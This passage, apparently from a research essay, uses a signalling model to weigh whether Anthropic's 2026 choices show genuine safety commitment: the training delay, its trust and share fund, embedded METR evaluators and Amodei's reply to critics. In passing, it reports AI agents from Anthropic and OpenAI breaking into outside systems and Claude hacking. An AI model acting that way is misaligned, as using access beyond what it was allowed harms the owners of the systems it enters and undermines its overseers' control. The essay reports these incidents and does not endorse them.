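Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If the company was still worth about $1.6 trillion, the rise added $112bn to its value, or roughly 100 times the largest loss in the table of launch dates. A company that expected this reaction would have postponed training whatever its motives.

The rise suggests that shareholders did not see the delay as a serious threat to profits, but it does not show that they valued the delay at $112bn. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption using AI. Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them, but buyers may have concluded that it had a very powerful model. The shares had also moved by more than this within their first week of trading.

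An opportunistic developer could also have postponed training just to protect its reputation. If being seen as committed to safety is worth 1% of the company's value, an opportunist that observers thought had a 50% chance of being committed would spend up to $8bn to keep their trust. That is seven times the largest estimated loss from the postponement.

Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to raise the price at which the company sold them. This counts against the most cynical explanation of the timing, but investors who might have disliked the delay had already paid. Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently decided" on it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company decided before the sale.

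Anthropic was also under unusual pressure to look careful. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and in mid-November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Democrats had won the House of Representatives, and their leader there had said that regulating AI would be a top priority. The new Congress meets in January, around when the six weeks end. These pressures made a reputation for caution more valuable to Anthropic, so the postponement is weaker evidence of commitment.

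But a committed developer would also have had a reason to act then. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If models are about to improve much faster, a developer should strengthen security before training the next one.

The prospectus does not settle which explanation is right. Anthropic slowed down alone a month after telling investors it would not. This may seem to its credit, but a postponement that loses only a few days of progress is hardly a change of strategy. If slowing down alone ever threatened Anthropic's position, its statement to investors, made under legal liability, would probably predict its behaviour better than a six-week delay.

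### A schedule that only insiders can see

Archimedes, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, asked whether anyone could tell if the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining several models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. It could then have described a normal gap between training runs as a sacrifice for safety. A run might also start late because chips arrive late or engineers find a fault in the data.

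Jacob Young replied that an employee would expose such a public lie. His argument is reasonable, given that so many people have changed jobs. Anthropic is also a listed company now, and shareholders could sue if it misled them about something this important. These risks would discourage Anthropic from inventing a delay, but less so from exaggerating one. If it had tentatively planned to start in November but doubted that it would be ready, very few people would know how serious the plan had been.

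Suppose that a quarter of large training runs slip by six weeks for ordinary reasons, and that an opportunist whose run has slipped always calls it a safety delay. Suppose also that an opportunist whose run is on schedule would postpone it 25% to 50% of the time, given the modest cost and the pressure on the company. Then between 44% and 63% of opportunists would have made Anthropic's announcement. If 70% of committed developers would have made it, the likelihood ratio is between 1.1 and 1.6, and an observer who started at 50% should now think it 53% to 62% likely that Anthropic is committed.

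If an embedded evaluator saw the original schedule and confirmed that the run was ready to start, the ratio would rise to between 1.4 and 2.8, and the probability to between 0.58 and 0.74. Anthropic would give up almost nothing by publishing that confirmation, and it could persuade observers more than a longer, unverifiable delay would.

### How rivals responded

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people, with each increase requiring proof of adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future.

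They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one did not, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Endorsing an unspecified limit, like the agreement voiced in September, requires no sacrifice from a developer.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", referring to the pause in September. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, describes this as a similar step to Anthropic's, but OpenAI had already taken it before Anthropic's announcement. Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei's essay appeared. Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will lead its competitors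 to adopt similar practices, but the first responses were proposals for rules rather than new delays.

OpenAI's pause shows that a frontier developer can stop training for a while and stay competitive, which suggests that an opportunist could do the same. But OpenAI paused after its agents had caused a public scandal, when carrying on as before would have looked reckless. Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside systems that summer, though Amodei says that this was not why Anthropic postponed training. A delay before anything goes wrong is better evidence of trustworthiness than a delay afterwards, if outsiders can be sure that nothing had gone wrong.

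### An unpromised delay and a kept promise

In November, Anthropic did roughly what its old policy would have required. Amodei said that the company's security and alignment did not yet meet the standard it wanted for the next model, which is close to the condition under which it had once promised to pause. Anthropic delayed training partly to protect model weights, although in February it had stopped promising the strongest protection for them. The delay is evidence against the view that version 3 would make Anthropic less careful. But it does not show that Anthropic keeps its promises, because the company was no longer promising to pause.

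A developer that has promised nothing can choose when to be careful. Suppose that a careful developer might postpone something on ten occasions in a year, and that on each occasion there is a 20% chance that an opportunist would lose little enough to postpone too. The opportunist then has an 89% chance of finding at least one such occasion, and it can publicise that one and keep quiet about the rest. If it had promised in advance to pause under one particular condition, there would be only a 20% chance that it could pause with so little loss when the condition arose, and outsiders would know to look for a breach.

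A large sacrifice that nobody expected is better evidence of what a developer values than a kept promise with the same cost, because nobody blames a developer for failing to make such a sacrifice. In the earlier model, full trust was worth $1,000m and keeping a promise had a net cost of $700m. Opportunists kept that promise about 43% of the time, because breaking it would have destroyed all trust in them. If nobody had promised anything, and observers still gave a developer that did nothing a 50% chance of being committed, the same sacrifice could earn an opportunist at most $500m in extra trust. That is less than the $700m cost, so the opportunist would not make it. Anthropic's postponement was unexpected, but it may not have been large.

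Promises also help competitors plan. Williams and Freund thought a pause under the old policy would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have spurred others to act. A rival can prepare to match a pause if it knows what would trigger one, but not if it learns about a delay after the delay has started and doesn't know what would cause the next.

Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time. The 14-day wait would be the easiest to formalise, because it has a fixed length and a fairly clear trigger. Anthropic would still have to define which models count as advancing the frontier, or it could avoid the wait by calling each new model a minor update. Starting the next training run in January will also be more informative if Anthropic publishes the security and alignment standard that the model had to meet. Otherwise, Anthropic could declare the standard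 met whenever the chips were ready.

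## Giving outsiders votes, shares or access

A developer can also try to earn trust by giving up some of its power. It can let outsiders choose its directors, set aside shares for the public good, or let assessors work inside its offices. The developer loses little at first, but it loses more later if the directors overrule it, it has to hand over the money, or the assessors publish something embarrassing. How much it expects to lose therefore depends on how it plans to behave and whether it can take the power back.

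### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted its directors to balance profit against the public good when their decisions would reach far beyond the company. The trustees hold Class T stock, which gives them votes for directors but no share of the profits. At first they could elect one of five directors, and this was to rise to two and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic kept that promise, and by October 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of seven directors (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026).

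Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic added a second special share, Class F. It belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many shares Anthropic later issues. The co-founders decide by majority how to cast those votes. If they cannot agree, the votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

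Suppose the executives want to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous. The trustees cannot forbid the release, because the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). But they can replace the directors they elected, and the new directors would have enough votes on the board to stop the release or dismiss the chief executive. The founders' 50.1% does not count in the election of these directors. However, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, who hold a class of stock that votes only on certain matters, side with them.

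| Decision | Who makes it | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Executives | The board |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | The trust, by replacing directors |
| Electing most directors | The trust | Founders and employees together |
| Electing the other directors | The founders | Nobody, though public shareholders decide if the founders deadlock |

The founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust would keep its majority of the board, and directors would then serve staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms make it harder for a new owner to take over the board quickly.

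### Would an opportunist accept these arrangements?

The founders give up nothing by having the founders' share. It takes power from investors, and founders would want it whether or not they could be trusted. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. The share does protect Anthropic from shareholders who would object to a costly delay, but it protects founders who want to go faster just as well, so its likelihood ratio is close to one.

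The trust is better evidence, because Anthropic's founders gave it a power they could have kept. But an opportunist might accept such a trust if it expected the trustees to be agreeable. The trustees choose their own successors, which helps their independence. Four of the five seats were filled in late October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

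The trust is not publicly known to have acted against management's wishes, and it has not used all of its power. According to loops's account, one of its four board seats had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. Finding a good director can take months, but trustees who expected a serious disagreement with him would have had a strong reason to hurry.

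Outsiders also cannot read the agreement that governs the trust. loops presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, but the size of that majority matters a great deal. If the founders and a few friendly investors could reach it, the trustees would have power only as long as those shareholders did not object to how they used it.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

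Directors with a public mission did overrule management at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board of its non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board had to take him back (Fortune, 2026). The directors most concerned with safety then lost their seats.

OpenAI's board had the formal authority it needed. The employees had no vote, but they could destroy the company by leaving, so their opinion decided the matter. Anthropic's structure gives its employees a formal role in a similar dispute. They own shares and would lose money if a fight damaged the company, so they might support the founders. But many joined because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, so the trustees might win a dispute over an obviously dangerous release.

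Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has had the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. These formal powers are greater than those of Anthropic's trust, which elects only a majority of directors and has no direct say over releases. But when the restructuring took effect, almost the same people sat on both of OpenAI's boards, so the foundation's directors had little reason to overrule decisions they had made at the company.

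OpenAI started as a non-profit, and after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, its foundation kept part of the control it already had. Anthropic's legal form already required its directors to weigh the public benefit alongside profit, but its shareholders elected all of those directors and could have continued to do so. Creating the trust is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's founders than keeping the foundation is about OpenAI's executives, even though the foundation has more power.

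Handing over power can be expensive when the recipients use it and the company cannot remove them. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it let the business keep an independent board. After Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, seven American states withdrew almost $1bn of pension money from Unilever, according to Fortune. The law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that the deal was "an ill-considered arrangement". An opportunist would be foolish to create a body that independent, so creating one would be good evidence of commitment, but nobody yet knows whether Anthropic's trust is that independent.

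### Shares set aside for the public

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 18, 2026) announced that the company would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders agreed. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It will not use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

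The prospectus, filed eight days later, lists the fund's holding as 846.8 million non-voting shares, worth about $70bn at the public offering price of $83. If being trusted is worth 1% of a $1.5tn company, or $15bn, an opportunist would not give away $70bn to gain that trust.

But Anthropic has not yet given the money away. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls the shares. A donation to an independent charity would be hard to reverse. Anthropic says it chose this form so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, and direct payments to workers might well be awkward for an ordinary charity. The same flexibility lets Anthropic give slowly or choose recipients that help its business. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), Ward reported that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund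 or who would receive the money.

An opportunist that planned to hand out only a tenth of the shares would expect to spend $7bn. If outsiders saw even odds that it was committed, it would pay up to $7.5bn to be fully trusted, so it might create the same fund. The timing would also suit an opportunist. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) described the announcement in the context of the approaching share sale and the public's growing hostility to AI. The best evidence will be how much money the fund pays out, and how soon.

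Anthropic's founders have promised more of their own money. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20bn at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them, or about $16bn each and $112bn in total. Founders who give away shares normally lose votes as well, but the special share lets these founders keep their voting power. Lichtenberg notes that each could give away 98% of the shares and still have a say in how the group casts its 50.1% of the votes. Until the shares are transferred, a founder may also delay or decide not to give them away.

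A founder may also be generous without being cautious. One who sincerely wants to spend a fortune on curing diseases may, for that very reason, want the company to grow as fast as possible. The fund adds to this temptation because its stake can increase with the company's value. If the baseline were $1.5tn and the company reached $2.25tn, the fund could own 7% of it, or $158bn. Someone who believed the money would save lives might struggle to accept a delay that put it at risk.

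The pledges may still make the founders somewhat more cautious. If a delay reduces Anthropic's value by 1%, a founder who keeps all of a $20bn stake loses about $200m. A founder who plans to give away four-fifths of it loses about $40m personally, and the causes lose about $160m. The pledge therefore weakens the founder's selfish reason to hurry, although the charitable reason remains.

OpenAI, by contrast, announced that it would not list its shares in 2026. A committed developer might stay private to avoid shareholders who want quick profits. An opportunist might do so to avoid disclosing its accounts and risks under legal liability, or to wait for a better price after Anthropic had raised so much of investors' money. A company that can raise money privately at a valuation of more than $1tn also gives up less by waiting. Since both kinds of developer have good reasons to postpone a listing,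 the decision is almost no evidence of which kind OpenAI is.

### Assessors with a desk and a laptop

In mid-September 2026, two weeks before the White House accord on outside auditors, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Outside testers usually get brief access to a finished model. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it, talk to staff and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

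A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started work. Anthropic was also using the consultancy Accenture and the biological-risk specialist SecureBio, and was talking to others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six people METR sent had Anthropic equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

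METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, as Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but Anthropic can remove confidential details. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster.

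That reason is plausible, since competitors would want to read a report on how a leading developer speeds up its research. But the public has to trust METR's judgment instead of checking it, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One important protection is that METR may reveal that Anthropic removed something and whether METR's findings depended heavily on it. This makes it harder for Anthropic to remove an embarrassing fact unnoticed, though it could still keep the fact itself secret.

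In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and too many friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to developers' employees, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can send them away.

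However, if a developer dismissed METR soon after admitting it, observers would notice and suspect that METR had found something. A less obvious danger is that evaluators might soften their findings to keep their access or fees. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture but said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping other companies use AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier.

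Donations can also tie an evaluator to a developer. Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donors attached no conditions, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations. But an organisation that depends on a company's staff for about a third of its income might hesitate to publish something that would ruin the company.

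### Why access costs more when there is something to hide

In the signalling model, the two kinds of developer differ only in v, the value the committed developer puts on the safety result. If v were zero, both would always make the same choice, and outsiders could not tell them apart by their promises. Giving evaluators access is different because its cost, c, depends on what they are likely to find.

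Let a be the cost of hosting outside evaluators, including staff time and the risk of leaks. Let h be the probability that they find and publish something damaging, and L the loss if they do, including any trust the developer loses. The expected cost of access is then c = a + hL. A developer with something to hide has a higher h, and therefore a higher c.

Suppose a is $100m, L is $3,000m and b, the side benefit of learning about faults early, is $50m. Full trust is still worth R = $1,000m. Neither developer in the table cares about safety for its own sake, so v is zero for both.

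| | Nothing to hide | Something to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting the evaluators, a | $100m | $100m |
| Chance of a damaging publication, h | 2% | 50% |
| Expected loss from publication, hL | $60m | $1,500m |
| Less side benefit, b | −$50m | −$50m |
| **Net cost** | **$110m** | **$1,550m** |
| Gain from access if it earns full trust | $890m | −$550m |

The developer with nothing to hide admits the evaluators and the other refuses, so observers can tell them apart even though both care only about money. This is the part of the model closest to Spence's original example, where the signal itself was also easier for the better type to send.

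The result depends on evaluators being able to find problems and publish them. With these figures, a developer with something to hide refuses only if h is above about 32%. Below 15%, it admits the evaluators whenever observers start at even odds, so observers learn nothing from their presence. If redactions keep four out of five damaging findings from the public, h falls from 50% to 10%, the net cost falls to $350m, and the developer with something to hide admits the evaluators too. Too few evaluators, poor tests and the fear of dismissal would have the same effect. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and is one of the organisations talking to Anthropic, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

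Paying for evaluation is much weaker evidence of trustworthiness than being exposed to it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years in building capacity for evaluation. Anthropic's investment comes to about $200m a year, or 0.3% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. An opportunistic developer could easily afford that, but would worry far more about six well-informed people with permission to publish.

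Refusing access does not prove that a developer has something to hide. A company with an unusually valuable research method might put *a*, the cost of granting access, at $1,500m because it fears that a visitor will take the secret to a rival, and so refuse even with a clean record. A rule that let developers redact research secrets but not evidence of danger would reduce this cost and make refusal more informative. But the same document can contain both, as METR's assessment seems to have shown.

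A developer's decision to accept access is also evidence only of what its managers expect evaluators to find. A developer may welcome evaluators because it does not know how badly its models behave. An opportunist that has so far had no reason to cut corners also has nothing to hide. Suppose that 10% of committed developers and 50% of opportunists are hiding something serious, and that all of them refuse access. Then 90% of committed developers and 50% of opportunists admit evaluators, a likelihood ratio of 1.8, and seeing a developer admit them raises an observer's probability that it is committed from 0.5 to 0.64. If being allowed to redact findings persuades half of those with something to hide to accept access, 95% of committed developers and 75% of opportunists admit evaluators, and the probability rises only to 0.56.

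Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators at all frontier developers. Granting access would then no longer show that a developer can be trusted, because every developer would have to do it. But if the evaluators answered to the government and the developer could not dismiss them, they would probably discover more, and the public would have less need to guess whether a company can be trusted.

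### How the trust, the fund and the evaluators score

| | Trust | Public benefit fund | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it voluntary? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and Anthropic committed before the accord |
| What was the net cost? | Little unless the trustees disagree with management | Up to $70bn, but little until the fund gives money away | Small for a developer with nothing to hide |
| Who could verify it? | Anyone can see the trustees and directors, but not the trust agreement | Investors can see the shares, but not yet who oversees them | METR can report that Anthropic redacted evidence, but not what it said |
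| Can Anthropic undo it? | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Largely, because Anthropic owns the fund | Yes, but people would notice |
| What did rivals do? | OpenAI's foundation has more formal power, which it inherited | OpenAI's foundation held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, also inherited | The accord's five other signatories promised outside auditors, who need not have an employee's access |

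Few people would have criticised the founders for not creating the trust, so suppose 60% of committed founders and 40% of opportunists would have created one like it. The probability that the founders are committed then rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the unpublished agreement makes the trust easy to dissolve, perhaps 55% of opportunists would have created it, and the probability rises only to 0.52. The fund justifies a similarly small increase for now. If 50% of committed developers and 40% of opportunists would have set it up before a share sale, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.56, and most of that increase depends on the doubtful assumption that generous founders are also careful.

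## How the cases compare, and what the comparison cannot show

The table shows how each case fares on the five questions. The last column gives how confident an observer who started at 0.5 should now be that the developer is committed, based on the estimates made for each case.

| Case | Voluntary? | Net cost | Who can verify it? | Can the developer undo it? | What did rivals do? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
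| Pledges, frameworks and routine reports | Less and less, as laws require them | About $33m, before commercial uses | Anyone can read them | Yes, by rewriting them | Nearly all did the same | **Pooling** (about 0.5): any opportunist can afford them |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Yes | $130m to $620m of expected profit, less goodwill | Anyone, from court records | Yes, but lost customers may not return | The three closest accepted similar terms | **Partial separation** (0.61 to 0.78): rivals chose differently |
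| Biology filter | Mostly | Unknown | Anyone can measure over-blocking, but not missed dangers | Yes, within days | Nobody has run the same test on their models | **Partial separation** (0.56 to 0.71): rivals may be just as strict |
| Delaying Mythos | Yes | Slightly below zero to $1.5bn | Outsiders can see the dates, but not the chip supply | Yes, on any day | None had a similar model | **Partial separation** (0.55 to 0.70): scarce chips may have made waiting cheap |
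| Ban on Chinese-controlled firms | Yes | Hundreds of millions, less the value of freed chips | Outsiders can see the rule, but not the lost sales | Yes, quietly | None had a similar rule at the time | **Partial separation** (0.60): the ban also hinders copying |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Small for a developer with nothing to hide | METR can report redactions | Yes, but people would notice | Promised auditors, perhaps with less access | **Partial separation** (0.56 to 0.64): redactions make access safer to grant |
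| Postponing training | Yes | $0 to $1.1bn | Only insiders | Yes | OpenAI had already paused | **Partial separation** (0.53 to 0.62): the run may have been late anyway |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | Little until trustees oppose management | Outsiders can see the trustees, but not the agreement | Yes, if founders and employees agree | OpenAI's foundation inherited more power | **Partial separation** (0.52 to 0.60): friendly trustees cost little |
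| Public Benefit Fund | Yes | Up to $70bn, but little so far | Investors can see the shares, but not who oversees them | Largely | OpenAI's foundation inherited its stake | **Partial separation** (0.56): Anthropic still owns the fund |

None of the cases distinguishes a trustworthy developer from an opportunist, because an opportunist could have had a reason to act the same way in each. The size of the sacrifice explains little of the ranking. The fund involves by far the most money but is among the weakest evidence, because Anthropic can still decide how much of it to give away.

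The Pentagon refusal, the biology filter and the Mythos delay could each justify a belief of 0.70 or more. In each case, outsiders can name the more profitable option Anthropic turned down. It could have signed the Pentagon's terms, loosened the filter for professional biologists in August, or launched Mythos in May with weaker safeguards. But nobody outside Anthropic knows whether a training run was ready to start in November, and the trustees have not publicly opposed management, so we can't tell what either decision cost.

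Tests of rival models and records of Anthropic's chip use could resolve most of the doubt about the filter and Mythos, but outsiders may never learn whether rivals signed the Pentagon's terms because they agreed with them or because it was convenient. Of the three cases, only the Pentagon refusal shows Anthropic keeping a limit it had already set, so it is the best evidence that the company keeps its word under pressure.

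### Nine criticisms and nine costly decisions

Anthropic's record was publicly debated in October 2026, after Politico published a draft federal AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that a mistake with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it later.

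Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought Anthropic's response avoided the main issue, and he listed nine reasons to doubt the company. Constantin reported that Amodei answered on October 21 with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a cost to Anthropic. The lists below follow Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange, and items in the same row are unrelated.

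| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's costly decisions |
|---|---|
| Building a team to design its own chips | Supporting SB 53 |
| Deals for $500bn of computing power | Very strict biology safeguards |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Delaying Mythos |
| Heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* |
| Dropping the promise to pause | The clash with the Pentagon |
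| Writing a weaker framework to satisfy SB 53 | Supporting export controls |
| The letter to Congress about Claude's hacking | Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms |
| Commenting that "you can't do safety from second place" | Extensive reports and model cards |
| The draft bill | Putting 5% of its shares into the public benefit fund |

Amodei dismissed the first four criticisms as ordinary business that predated his call to slow frontier development. His strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", is to show that a leading company can be careful, so that others have to match it. A committed developer that believes in this strategy would buy as many chips as an opportunist, so the purchases have a likelihood ratio close to one. They matter more to the question of whether the strategy is wise.

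He defended the new scaling policy and the separate compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better. Of those three, the draft bill is the most informative, because Anthropic wrote it for a few congressional offices rather than the public, and a developer that wants to look careful has less reason to do so in private. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite part of the bill, but an opportunistic developer would also do that after a leak.

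Acts that suggest a developer is not committed have likelihood ratios below one. Suppose that 20% of committed developers and 40% of opportunists would have circulated such a bill. A committed developer might do so because it thinks Congress will pass nothing stronger. The ratio would then be 0.5, which would halve the odds that Anthropic is committed. The Pentagon refusal had a ratio of between 1.6 and 3.5, so an observer who counted both acts, and thought them unrelated, would put the probability that Anthropic is committed between 0.44 and 0.64, instead of between 0.61 and 0.78 based on the refusal alone.

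Both lists can also fairly describe one company. A developer that would give up $1bn for safety, but not $10bn, would turn away customers and block biologists. It would also drop a promise to pause if keeping it might mean losing its place at the frontier. Amodei's list shows some of what Anthropic has been willing to give up, and Calvin's suggests where that willingness ends. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best one available and still fall short of what the situation requires.

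### Can critics explain away any sacrifice?

Amodei also pointed out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for every decision on his list. He is right, and this is a fair complaint against critics who do no more than suggest one. If a possible selfish motive were enough to dismiss an act, no act could be evidence, and observers would have to treat a company that gave away half its revenue like one that gave away nothing.

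But a motive can also be real, and then we should ask how often it would have led an opportunist to do the same thing. A wish for publicity might lead many opportunists to announce that a model is too dangerous to sell. It would lead far fewer to store business customers' data for 30 days, an unpopular policy that most of the public never hears about. A good alternative explanation also predicts something that outsiders could check. If a shortage of chips explains the Mythos delay, Anthropic's records from April should show that it had no chips to spare.

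Explaining each decision by a different self-interested motive is less plausible than explaining them all by one. If nine unrelated motives each had a 50% chance of being strong enough to move an opportunist, the chance that all nine were strong enough would be 1 in 512. Amodei's argument therefore works well against critics who need a separate motive for each of the nine decisions. It is weaker against a critic who says that Anthropic wants to be known as the safe AI company, because that motive alone could explain most of the decisions.

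Anthropic's investors have provided some evidence about its motives. The Information interviewed several of them for an article that 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) translated into Chinese. Some complained that Amodei would not listen even to experienced technology executives about serious threats to the company, such as the Pentagon dispute. He also rejected a director's proposal to improve the company's image with a campaign promoting AI's benefits in areas such as drug discovery. Anthropic later ran a television advertisement that opened with bleak images, including a row of tombstones.

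These investors evidently did not think his decisions were good for their shares. That counts against profit as the hidden motive, though unhappy investors may be more willing to talk to journalists. However, one of them said Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. A leader may ignore advice because he cares about safety, wants power or is certain that he is right. The model does not account for a developer that gives up money for reasons unrelated to safety or reputation.

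### One company that chose its own examples

Most of the costly cases come from Anthropic, and five of them are on a list Amodei chose himself. Such a list is weaker evidence than a complete record. Suppose a frontier developer makes 100 important decisions in a year. A committed developer chooses the safer option in 30% of them, and an opportunist does so in 10%, when it happens to benefit. The committed developer can almost certainly list nine safe decisions, but the opportunist also has a 68% chance of making at least nine. A list of nine therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, which raises the probability that the developer is committed from 0.5 to about 0.6.

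Critics choose their examples too. In the same year, the committed developer would make about 70 decisions that did not favour safety and the opportunist about 90, so Calvin could easily find nine such decisions at either company. Observers need to know how many decisions each side had to choose from, or judge each example by how surprising it would be if the developer were committed.

The best reply is that Anthropic did not choose all of the occasions. Hegseth forced the Pentagon dispute on it, and its rivals faced similar demands. Observers could extend this approach by choosing a type of decision in advance, such as every frontier model release in 2027, and comparing what all the developers did. Rosenstock suggests a broader version, in which observers judge companies by the signals they give off in ordinary business as well as by their explicit commitments.

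Anthropic's prominence in the evidence also makes it hard to draw conclusions about its rivals, which may have made fewer sacrifices or may have publicised theirs less. OpenAI halted training of an advanced model in August 2026, and Google withdrew from a $100m drone contest after an ethics review. A reader who judged those companies only by their lack of a list like Amodei's would miss both decisions.

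### When several acts have the same cause

We can multiply the likelihood ratios of two costly acts only if, among developers of the same kind, performing one act makes the other neither more nor less likely. Suppose committed developers perform each act 90% of the time and opportunists 30% of the time, so each act has a ratio of 3. If the acts are independent in this sense, 81% of committed developers and 9% of opportunists perform both. The combined ratio is 9, so seeing both acts raises the probability that a developer is committed from 0.5 to 0.9.

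Now suppose that a quarter of opportunists build a brand around safety. This group performs each act 90% of the time, and other opportunists 10% of the time. The overall rate for opportunists is still 30%, so each act by itself still has a ratio of 3. But 21% of opportunists now perform both acts, and most of these are in the group with the brand strategy.

| | Committed developers that do both | Opportunists that do both | Combined ratio | Belief |
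|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent acts | 81% | 9% | 9 | 0.90 |
| Acts that share a brand strategy | 81% | 21% | 3.9 | 0.79 |

The first act raises belief to 0.75 in either case. With a shared brand strategy, the second adds only 0.04, because an opportunist that performed the first act is probably building a brand and would likely perform the second too.

The estimate for Anthropic depends heavily on whether its cases are independent. Multiplying the ratios for the eight cases of partial separation gives between about 7 and 160, which would put the probability that the company is committed between 87% and more than 99%. If a single strategy lay behind all eight, the probability could be close to the one for the Pentagon refusal alone.

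A reputation for safety can help a developer recruit. In the second part of his essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. A committed developer might well use its reputation this way to improve the industry, but an opportunist would also value the recruits, and any act that attracts them is partly an investment.

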